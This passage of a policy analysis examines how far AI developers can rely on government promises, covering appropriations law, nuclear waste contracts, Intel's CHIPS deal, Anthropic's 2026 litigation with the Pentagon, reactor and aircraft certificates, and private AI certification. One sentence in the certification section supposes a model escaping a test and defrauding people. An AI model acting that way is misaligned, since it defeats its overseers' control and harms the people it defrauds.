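Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only if Congress has appropriated it. The Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing the government to spending before Congress provides the money, or to more than it provides, unless another law allows them to. An official therefore cannot normally sign an open-ended promise to cover a company's losses. The savings bank regulators could do so because a 1978 law let them guarantee a buyer against loss from a merger. A developer would want a similar statute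 before relying on a guarantee from the Commerce Department.

Once the government has made a valid commitment, a shortage of money is a much weaker excuse for breaking it. Midpage's case summary, *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), cites a 2012 Supreme Court decision holding that the government's obligations remain enforceable even if an agency's appropriation is too small to meet them.

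The insurers in the *Maine* case relied on a statute and had no contract. President Obama's health care law of 2010 created new insurance markets, where insurers could not yet tell how sick their new customers would be. For the first three years, the law promised to share the risk with them, and it set a formula for paying insurers whose plans lost more than expected. Congress then passed spending provisions that barred the use of certain health funds for these payments, according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Holds That the Federal Government Is Obligated* (2020). The payments fell short by more than $12 billion, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That The Federal Government Must Reimburse Health Insurers* (2020).

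In April 2020 the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that the government owed insurers the full amount set by statute. Willamette Law Online's *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020) explains that the statute created a duty to pay, which insurers could enforce under the Tucker Act. Congress had withheld the money, but that did not cancel the debt. A law requiring the government to pay developers a set sum if it withdraws their access to compute could be just as binding, though Congress could still openly repeal the payment formula for later years.

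The money for the insurers would come from the Judgment Fund, which pays court judgments and settlements when no other appropriation is available, according to JD Supra. Congress created the fund in 1956 and exempted it from annual approval (Greene, 2015). It has no fixed limit. Before 1956, Congress often had to approve the money for an award, so a company could win its case and still wait for a hostile legislature to pay. The fund now pays most judgments and settlements against the government, according to *The Judgment Fund* (2015). Greene counted more than $3 billion in payments in 2014, almost twice the 2013 total.

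*Winstar* was an exception, because the Justice Department's *Appropriate Source for Payment of Judgments and Settlements* concluded that the successor to the savings banks' insurance fund had to pay those awards. Congress could also pass a law barring the Judgment Fund from paying a certain kind of claim. But Congress would then be openly refusing to pay a debt that a court had confirmed, which is politically harder than leaving an item out of next year's budget.

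### The nuclear waste contracts

The longest test of such promises began with the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. Under standard contracts that the Energy Department published the next year, nuclear plant owners paid fees and the department agreed to start removing their spent fuel by 31 January 1998, but it has never done so. In 1996, before the deadline, a federal appeals court established that the government was liable, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012). Another ruled in 2000 that the government had partially breached the contracts, as the U.S. Court of Federal Claims later noted.

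The government had paid nuclear utilities $565 million over spent fuel by July 2009, according to congressional testimony by Cawley (2009), and at least $7.4 billion by September 2019, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S. Has Paid $7.4B to Nuclear Utilities Over Spent Fuel* (2019). Morgan Lewis' *US Spent Fuel Storage Liability Increases While Other Countries Develop Geologic Repositories* (2024) puts the total at about $11.1 billion and cites a 2024 audit's projection of a further $37.6 billion to $44.5 billion.

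The Judgment Fund has paid the plant owners much of the cost of storing the fuel themselves, without a new vote in Congress, but they still have the fuel. The damages have put little pressure on the Energy Department because they do not come out of its budget. A developer that won damages for lost computing power could similarly have money but still lack the power or permits it needed to train a model on time.

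About 17 years ago, the Energy Department also began to promise less, using an amended contract for new reactors. Center on Global Energy Policy's *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors* explains that the department may now finish collecting a new reactor's spent fuel as late as ten years after its original operating licence expires. Such licences usually last 40 years, so the department would have about 50 years from the reactor's opening. The amended contract also limits what the government owes if it fails again. American Nuclear Society's *Amended DOE standard contract reduces SNF responsibility, report says* (2026) reports that Bowen and Ponangi, who wrote the commentary, argue that these changes weakened the original promise. The old contracts continued to protect existing plants, but companies planning new ones had to accept worse terms.

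In 2011 the industry also sued over the fees. The courts told the department to stop collecting them because it had no disposal programme, and the department stopped in 2014. An AI developer could ask for a clause that suspended its own payments or duties as soon as the government stopped meeting its obligations. If the suspended duties included safety tests, however, the public would bear the risk created by the government's breach.

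### Intel's grant becomes a shareholding

A company with a contract may still accept new terms without going to court. The Biden administration awarded the chipmaker Intel up to $7.9 billion for American factories under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law to expand chip production, and a further $3.2 billion to make secure chips for the military. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion of this money. That month President Trump publicly accused Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, of having conflicts of interest. A couple of weeks later, the government announced that it was taking about a tenth of the company (Price and Liedtke 2025).

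Intel agreed to issue the government 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or $8.9 billion. The government paid with $5.7 billion of unpaid CHIPS grants and the $3.2 billion for secure chips, so Intel had to give up shares for money it had won as grants. TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* (2025) confirms that the government put in no new cash. Project Blue's *US government acquires 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025) puts the share price at about 20 per cent below the market.

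This resembles hold-up, since Intel had already put money into its factories when the terms changed. But Intel was in a weak position. It lost $2.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and ETCentric's *U.S. Is Taking 10 Percent Intel Stake in Equity for Grants Deal* notes doubts about whether it could have met the conditions of its grants. Intel also got concessions in return. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, and Converge Digest reports that the government dropped its right to reclaim money under the earlier grants.

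That concession weakened the public's protection, because a right to reclaim money gives a company a reason to build what it promised. The government kept only the narrower safeguard of an option to buy more shares cheaply if Intel's stake in its chip-making business falls below 51 per cent. The renegotiation therefore both worsened Intel's terms and relaxed its obligations. AI developers need export licences and federal contracts as well as money, so they may likewise accept a bad settlement rather than sue a government that can hurt them in other ways. Anthropic's dispute over its Pentagon contract will have reminded them of that risk.

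### State promises and English law

The US Constitution's Contract Clause forbids states, but not Congress, from passing laws "impairing the obligation of contracts". In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court used it to stop Georgia from cancelling land grants that an earlier legislature had made. Courts that find a breach of the clause usually strike down the new law, so a company can keep what the state promised, whereas a federal contractor can normally expect only money when the government breaks a contract.

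States can still change a contract for a good enough public purpose. Courts now ask whether a law seriously impairs the contract and whether it is a reasonable way to serve an important public aim. They examine the law more closely when a state is escaping its own debts. In 1977, for example, the Supreme Court stopped New Jersey from repealing a promise to holders of public bonds. But a state cannot bargain away its power to protect health and safety. Mississippi granted a company a charter to run lotteries and banned lotteries a year later, and in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880) the Court upheld the ban. A clearly worded tax exemption for a data centre is therefore fairly safe, but a state's promise never to regulate the models that a company trains there would give the company very little protection.

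In England, Parliament can even cancel a right to compensation, as it did in 1965 after the courts had found that the government owed Burmah Oil for installations that British forces destroyed in the Second World War. Under a separate rule against fettering discretion, ministers and public bodies cannot contract away a power that they must exercise in the public interest. In the *Amphitrite* case of 1921, the British government had assured the owners of a Swedish ship that the ship could leave port if it carried approved cargo, but then refused to let it go. The owners lost because the judge held that the government could not restrict its future executive action in this way.

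The government is still bound by its ordinary commercial contracts under the English rule. British contracts for privately financed hospitals and schools have long made the public authority pay for certain changes in the law, which gives a company much the same protection as the savings banks had. A British agreement with an AI developer could include the same kind of clause. A minister's promise not to use a regulatory power would be much less secure.

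### A ten-year agreement on safety and compute

Suppose an American developer and the Energy Department sign a ten-year agreement using the figures from the earlier investment example. The developer spends $2 billion upfront on security and testing. The department provides a site and power on federal land, worth $400 million to the developer at the end of each year. The government withdraws just after the developer receives the third year's benefit. The table shows how an American court might treat some possible clauses.

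| Clause | Could a court enforce it? | Likely sum |
|---|---|---|
| "The United States will add no safety duties for ten years" | No. The department cannot bind Congress. | Nothing |
| The government pays the cost of new federal safety duties, up to $500 million | Yes, if a statute lets the department promise this | The proven extra cost, up to $500 million |
| The department provides the site and power for ten years | Yes, through damages | Up to $2.08 billion, less whatever the developer can replace |
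| The government may end the agreement for its convenience | Yes, in the government's favour | At most about $0.8 billion, plus some profit on finished work |
| The government pays $0.69 billion if it withdraws early | Yes, if the sum is a fair estimate of the loss and a statute allows it | $0.69 billion |
| Officials will approve all the developer's export licences | Probably not. The Energy Department does not control them. | Nothing |

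The $2.08 billion is the value, on the day of withdrawal, of seven more yearly benefits of $400 million, discounted at 8 per cent a year. The developer must also try to limit its loss. If it can find another site that provides three-quarters of the benefit, it loses $100 million a year and its claim falls to $0.52 billion.

Under a convenience clause, the developer would recover its costs at best. It has spent $2 billion and received benefits worth $1.2 billion, which leaves $0.8 billion to recover. It might get less, because the government could argue that some of the security spending was for the developer's own benefit and still protects its models.

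Delay reduces the value of all these sums. The Court of Federal Claims adds interest to an award only if the contract or a statute provides for it. Without interest, $2.08 billion paid ten years after the breach is worth only $0.96 billion at the time of the breach. If the developer thinks it has an even chance of winning, its claim is worth about $0.48 billion before legal costs. A fixed payment of $0.69 billion, due immediately, would therefore be worth more to the developer than a lawsuit for $2.08 billion.

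The developer should therefore ask for a set payment, a short deadline and interest, and make sure Congress has authorised all three. It should also avoid structuring the deal as a government purchase. Ordinary purchasing law limits multi-year contracts to five years, so a ten-year purchase would need special authority as well as a way to avoid the convenience clause.

The agreement would do much less for the public if the government lost interest in safety. If the developer skipped its tests, officials could sue or take back the site, but they could also waive the tests without asking anyone. Outsiders could rarely enforce the agreement themselves. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let health clinics sue drug companies for overcharging them in breach of pricing agreements with the federal government, although the agreements existed to keep the clinics'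 prices down. The parties could give an outside body, such as a university testing centre, an express right to enforce the testing duties, but neither officials nor developers have much reason to offer one.

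## What courts protect when a government turns against a developer

A developer can go to court when the government turns against it, even if it has no contract or promise to enforce. American agencies must give sound reasons for their decisions, the Constitution requires fair procedure before the government takes away certain interests, and officials may not punish people or companies for speech. These protections limit how and why officials act more than what they may decide, so a developer that wins usually gains time or a new decision rather than a lasting right to the old terms.

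| Protection | What the developer must show | What it usually wins | What the government can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoned decisions** | The agency ignored something important, such as reliance on its old policy, or gave a reason that the evidence contradicts | The court cancels the decision or sends it back | Decide the same thing again with better reasons |
| **Due process** | The government took away a protected interest without fair notice or a chance to reply | Notice and a chance to reply | Listen, then reach the same result |
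| **Ban on punishing speech** | Speech was a substantial reason for the action, and the government cannot prove it would have acted anyway | An order to stop the punishment | Take a similar step for a lawful reason |

### Reasons and reliance

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, federal courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court explained what this means when an agency changes its policy. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, but in 2004 it decided that even one could break its rules. The Court held, by five votes to four, that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing course and have good reasons for the new policy. The agency doesn't have to prove that those reasons are better than the old ones, but it must explain itself more fully if it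 is contradicting its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

When the case returned in 2012, the Court threw out the findings against Fox because the commission had not given fair notice before the broadcasts, but it did not strike down the stricter policy. A data-centre operator could make a similar argument if the Commerce Department tried to use the new reading of the remote-access rules to penalise deals signed before that reading.

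Reliance mattered most in *DHS v. Regents* (2020). In 2017 the Trump administration moved to end a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. They had enrolled in degrees, started businesses and bought homes. The government pointed out that the programme had never promised them lasting rights. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that this might reduce the weight of their reliance but did not excuse officials from considering it. A warning that the government may revoke a developer's trusted status would therefore weaken the developer's claim of reliance without ruling it out.

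Everyone in the case agreed that the government could end the programme, and the Court said that officials could decide that other concerns outweighed reliance. But nearly three years had passed by the time it ruled, and the administration left office seven months later with the programme still running. Such a delay can be worth a lot to a developer. In the earlier investment example, two years' notice of a reversal was enough to make the investment worthwhile. A lawsuit has a similar effect only if the court suspends the reversal while the case proceeds, and a developer cannot count on that when it invests.

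The same rule can protect people who relied on a safety duty. In 1981 the Reagan administration repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone. Officials issued a new rule the next year. Opponents of a formal repeal of AI testing duties could use this precedent, but they would struggle if officials simply stopped enforcing the duties, because courts have presumed since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that they cannot review such a choice.

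This protection has two large gaps for AI developers. The president is not an "agency" under the 1946 act, so Trump did not have to give reasons for revoking Biden's orders. In 2018 Congress exempted export controls from this kind of review. A company can still argue that a chip rule exceeds the Commerce Department's powers or violates the Constitution, but not simply that officials failed to consider its reliance on the earlier policy.

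English courts sometimes go further than American ones. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority promised a severely disabled woman a home for life and then decided to close the building. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise because it had no overriding reason to break it. English judges mostly reserve this protection for clear promises to a few people and are reluctant to use it against broad changes of policy.

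### Fair procedure and speech

A due process claim requires the loss of a protected interest, such as property or the right to compete for government work. Damage to a company's reputation is not enough alone, but it can be when it comes with a legal penalty. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites the case of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for some contracts. On 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Hesai because the Pentagon had not given it a proper chance to respond. The court sent the matter back but left the label in place.

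Retaliation claims depend on the government's motive. The developer must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. Such claims protect a developer that officials single out for criticising them, but are little help against a costly rule that applies to every developer.

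### The break between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested all three protections. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. Despite these restrictions, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks. It also awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

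That autumn the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on a new internal platform and demanded a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that existing law did not account for how AI could be used to watch Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February.

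At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

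One law, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The other, section 4713 of title 41, comes from a 2018 act on federal purchasing. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore sued there over section 4713 and in a federal trial court in California over section 3252 and the two posted directives.

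### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin blocked both directives and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, less than a month after the directives were issued. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, according to Mondaq, and called the measures unlawful retaliation.

Much of Judge Lin's reasoning concerned a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, which was the only analysis behind the designation. Michael wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. It cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Michael was also negotiating the contract, and the day after the designation he emailed Amodei that they were "very close here". Lin thought he was unlikely to have written this to a company he believed might sabotage the military.

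The memorandum also warned that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped making the claim. Judge Lin held that due process required the Pentagon to hear from Anthropic before acting, partly because the company could easily have corrected the mistake.

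She also found that the designation did not fit section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had made the legally required declaration that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that he had considered any.

The judgment did not restore the business relationship. Lin (2026) had said in the March order that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could switch suppliers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude".

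### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

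The main question was what Congress meant by a supply-chain risk. Section 4713 applies to "any person" who might sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce" functions the buyer does not want, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that reading, Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks.

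Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the National Law Review, she would have limited "otherwise manipulate" to deliberate subversion or deception because the phrase follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor that enforced restrictions officials disliked, even if the restrictions were lawful and applied in good faith.

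| Question | Judge Lin, section 3252 and the directives | D.C. Circuit majority, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes, because the law refers to an "adversary" | No, because the law refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it responded to failed contract talks |
| Did Anthropic have a right to reply first? | Yes, because there was no emergency | No, because the Pentagon needed to act quickly |
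| Were less intrusive measures available? | Hegseth failed to consider them properly | He could reasonably choose a clean break |
| What happened to the measures? | The court struck them down | The designation remains in force |

The two readings of the laws are compatible, since Congress used different words. Katsas accepted that Judge Lin could reasonably find that Anthropic had no hostile motive. The findings on speech are much harder to reconcile. The Pentagon was willing to keep negotiating after Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety. The majority thought this showed that speech was not the cause, while Judge Lin thought it showed that the security fears were not genuine. She was also reviewing the two directives, which attacked Anthropic's ideology directly.

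The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that the missing procedure was harmless because a reply would not have changed Hegseth's decision. There is some evidence for this, since the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). But an official who has already announced a decision as final may be less open to argument than one who has not yet decided.

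On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of late November there was no public report of a settlement, a petition to the Supreme Court or a decision on rehearing.

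### The government's case

A military buyer has good reason to avoid a supplier whose restrictions might stop an operation. Michael testified that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. No commander would want to depend on such a call. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove the officials who decide how to use force but not a company's executives.

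Ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from other military suppliers' tools, as Michael pointed out in a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, and asked who supplies the Pentagon "besides weapons developers". But the California record describes narrower restrictions, and Judge Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with unsuitable subcontractors.

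These arguments justify choosing another supplier, and they give some support to keeping Claude out of contractors' military work. They do not explain why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude, or why a company that made boots for the army could not use it for its accounts. The government conceded in California that Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott.

### A government with several levers

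Anthropic won one case but remained excluded from Pentagon work under the other. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes, "the government only had to win once". If a developer had a 70 per cent chance of defeating each measure in court, and the results were independent, it would have a 49 per cent chance of defeating both of two measures and a 34 per cent chance of defeating all of three. The real chances are probably better, because the cases share many facts and a court that accepts one argument may accept the next, but each extra measure still gives the government another chance to win.

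Some measures are also very hard to challenge. Judge Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's boycott by quietly declining to give new contracts to companies that ignored it. A supplier could rarely prove why it had lost a bid. The export-control directive that forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June came from another department under a different law, and neither of these cases dealt with it.

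Delay also helped the government. The Pentagon's original deadline for removing Claude, 180 days from 5 March, passed more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Mondaq notes that Anthropic could not recover damages for lost business even if it won. By the August ruling, contractors had rebuilt their tools around rival models, and nothing required them to switch back.

But the March injunction did stop the measure that threatened Anthropic most, by keeping the boycott from taking hold. Anthropic had estimated that the directives and designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its rising valuation may have hurt its other case, because the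 D.C. Circuit cited it as a reason to doubt that the label had damaged Anthropic's reputation. A small developer with mainly military customers might have failed before either court ruled.

### Whether the safety terms were secure

Anthropic's two restrictions lasted about two years, until the Pentagon decided it no longer wanted them. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use, so the terms depended on the Pentagon's compliance and its willingness to continue the relationship.

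No court ordered Anthropic to drop its terms, and the government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic could keep its restrictions, but it lost the Pentagon as a customer. Hegseth had already ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of its break with Anthropic. The public therefore lost whatever protection Anthropic's terms had provided in the Pentagon's use of AI.

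The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also discourage developers from training safety limits into their models. The majority would apparently call it manipulation when a developer trains a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks. Ordinary safety training does not automatically make a company a supply-chain risk, because officials must also find that excluding the product is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But the majority accepted Hegseth's findings on both points without requiring a detailed review of how the Pentagon used Claude. A developer that wants military customers now has a reason to avoid restrictions that officials might dislike. Congress would have to impose Anthropic's two restrictions on the Pentagon itself to keep them in force whichever company supplied the model.

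## Certificates that a regulator cannot easily reopen

Courts mostly help a developer after the government has acted against it. A certificate can protect the developer earlier by settling in advance when a regulator may ask for more. The regulator checks the applicant against a standard as it stands on a set date, and a finality rule then limits the grounds for reopening the approval. Without that rule, the regulator could demand a harder test the day after the developer passed.

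When a certificate is difficult to reopen, its holder faces less risk of reversal, but the regulator is less able to act on what it learns later. American regulators of nuclear power, aircraft and wildlife habitat have each balanced these effects differently.

### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, calls a new requirement for an approved plant a backfit. Under its backfit rule (10 CFR 50.109), the NRC must normally prepare a written analysis before imposing one. The analysis must show that the change would bring "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of public health and safety or of security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs.

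The rule covers changes to a plant's equipment, procedures and organisation. It also covers a new staff interpretation of an old regulation, so the NRC cannot avoid the test by reinterpreting its own rules. The data-centre operators that faced a new interpretation of export law in November 2026 had no such protection.

The NRC can skip the cost test when the plant is breaking its licence, existing rules or its own written commitments, when the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or when the NRC is redefining what adequate protection requires. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it might have let the NRC consider costs when deciding how much protection was adequate. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the court upheld the new version in 1989.

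The strength of the promise depends on how sparingly the NRC uses these exceptions. In 2015 its staff told the power company Exelon that two Illinois plants did not comply with the rules, although the NRC had approved the relevant arrangements more than a decade earlier. Exelon appealed within the agency, and a senior official ruled in its favour in 2016. The staff had changed their view of what the rules required, but this did not make the old approvals a mistake.

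After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered American plants to install better gauges in their spent fuel pools, and it exempted itself from the backfit rule to do so. The gauges were a sensible precaution, but the exemption shows that an agency can set aside a limit it wrote for itself.

A reactor designer can get similar protection before anyone builds a plant. The NRC certifies a standard design by issuing a regulation, and a company that later applies to build the design does not have to reargue the questions already settled. Under section 52.63, the NRC can change a certified design only through another rulemaking and only on listed grounds, such as adequate protection, a material error, or a substantial safety gain that justifies its cost. The change must generally apply to every plant that uses the design, so the NRC could not easily single out one owner.

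Recent changes favour designers. In 2025 the NRC extended the life of design certifications from 15 years to 40. In May of that year, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 also directed the NRC to revise its rules within 18 months and set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction has begun. A higher threshold makes the promise to builders firmer but leaves the public more exposed if the original review missed a safety problem.

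An AI regulator would struggle to apply the NRC's cost test today. Engineers can estimate how much a new pump would reduce the chance of core damage because they know the plant's parts and how often such parts fail. Nobody has comparable figures for how much a new safety evaluation would reduce the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon. If the regulator had to prove a substantial gain, it might never be able to add the evaluation, but if it could rely on "adequate protection" without defining the term, the developer would have little assurance that its certificate was final.

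### Aircraft

A type certificate is the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of an aircraft design. The FAA generally judges the design by the standards in force on the day the manufacturer applied. An application for a large airliner stays valid for five years, so the manufacturer has that long to develop the aircraft without facing new general standards. The FAA can still add special conditions for novel features that the standards do not cover. The certificate has no expiry date unless the FAA sets one.

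Manufacturers often modify an approved design instead of starting again. Under the changed product rule, section 21.101 of title 14, the modified aircraft must generally meet the latest standards. But the manufacturer can keep older standards if the change is not significant, if the change does not affect the part in question, or if meeting the latest standards would be impractical or add little to safety.

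This generous treatment comes with a strong power to reopen certificates. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires owners to inspect the aircraft, repair them or stop flying them. The FAA issues hundreds of these directives a year. It does not compensate owners or manufacturers, and in an emergency it can act without first asking for comments.

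The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong. The FAA approved it in March 2017 as an amendment to a 1967 certificate. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. After the sensor gave false readings, two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

An international panel of aviation regulators reviewed the approval in 2019 and recommended changing the rule for modified products so that regulators assess every change by its effect on the whole aircraft. The MAX had also kept an older system for warning pilots of faults, because the FAA had accepted that meeting the latest standard would be impractical. Old standards explain only part of the failure. Boeing also made the software more powerful late in development, and newer standards would not have helped much when some of the FAA officials who had to judge the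 aircraft did not know about that change.

The FAA also had the power to reopen the certificate and used it too timidly. After the first crash it ordered new instructions for pilots. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It eventually grounded the aircraft for 20 months, but only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

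Congress then made a safety commitment to the public and later relaxed it. A 2020 law barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX that month, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

### Landowners and endangered species

The Endangered Species Act prohibits people from harming protected animals, which can include destroying their habitat. Since 1982, landowners have been able to get permits to harm some animals while logging or building if they carry out a habitat conservation plan. The government issued only 14 permits in the first ten years. Landowners feared that they would set aside land under a plan and then face demands for more if the species kept declining.

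In 1994 the Interior Department responded with a policy called "No Surprises", which it made a regulation in 1998. Under this policy, if unforeseen circumstances arise, the government will not require more land, water or money from a landowner who is properly carrying out the plan, or place new restrictions on land that the plan left available for use. The promise lasts as long as the permit, which can be 50 years or more.

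Under the regulation, the plan should state what the landowner will do about foreseeable changes, such as fire or disease, and the government can enforce those terms. The government must prove that something unforeseen has happened before it can adjust how the landowner manages land already set aside for conservation, and it must find any extra land or money elsewhere. The regulation did not provide a fund for this.

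By the late 1990s the government had issued more than 200 permits. The new promise probably contributed, though the department was also promoting conservation plans in other ways.

Conservation groups argued in court that the promise put landowners' certainty ahead of the animals' survival. For years the case centered on a companion rule about when the government could revoke a permit. In 2003 a federal judge in Washington struck down the revocation rule because officials had adopted it without proper public comment. The next year he barred the government from giving new assurances until it fixed this. Officials reissued the rule in December 2004, and the judge upheld both rules in 2007. Under the revocation rule, the government can cancel a permit if continuing the permitted activity would appreciably reduce the species' chance of survival and recovery and nobody has remedied the problem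 in time.

No Surprises resembles the insurance that the savings banks thought they had bought. But if the government has set no money aside, it may do nothing for the species. An AI version would need a budget for extra tests or defences. Without one, the public would bear the risk.

### Private certificates in return for legal protection

Most proposals for AI certificates would protect developers from lawsuits rather than from new rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out a detailed version. A government commission would license private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry. Developers could choose to have one of these bodies certify them against its safety and security standards and audit them every year.

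A certified developer would get a safe harbour, which is legal protection for following a stated standard. People could not sue the developer in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, for harm its customers caused by misusing its models. Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity supply, whose owners are not liable when a customer uses them to commit fraud. He also fears that judges and juries without technical knowledge would otherwise write the first real safety standards, one unusual case at a time.

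The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or claims under other laws such as consumer protection. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if a model escaped from a test and defrauded people. For the largest harms, such as incidents with more than $500 million in property damage, lawmakers could withhold full protection and instead have the law presume that the developer took reasonable care unless victims prove otherwise.

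The private body could withdraw protection from a developer that broke its standards. The commission could also revoke the private body's licence for negligence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. Ball includes this to give developers a strong reason to avoid the most lenient certifiers, but it weakens the promise to a developer that has done nothing wrong. If a certifier had a 3 per cent chance each year of losing its licence over another client's conduct, a careful developer would have about a 26 per cent chance of losing its protection that way within ten years.

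To limit political interference, the proposed commission would include members from several agencies and others appointed by Congress and the president. It would judge applicants on technical ability and have no broad power to write rules. Even so, revoking one certifier's licence could expose several developers to lawsuits at once. A law based on the proposal should therefore define negligence, give developers time to find another certifier, and state whether they remain protected for misuse that occurred before the revocation.

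The bargain benefits the public only if the private standards achieve more than fear of lawsuits would. Victims of misuse would lose a source of compensation, and the plan includes no fund to replace it. Developers may also disagree about the value of the offer; Anthropic has opposed a safe harbour.

### Paying certifiers to find problems

Ball drew on regulatory markets, an idea developed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In such a market, the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and AI companies must hire one of them. Competition among the regulators is supposed to make them inventive, but it could also make them lenient.

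*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government should pay such regulators. The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, which copy strategies that do well. A regulator can invest in good testing tools, or save the money and catch no unsafe companies. Companies see which it has done and then decide whether to develop AI safely. An unsafe company moves faster and is more likely to win the market, unless a regulator catches it and slows it down.

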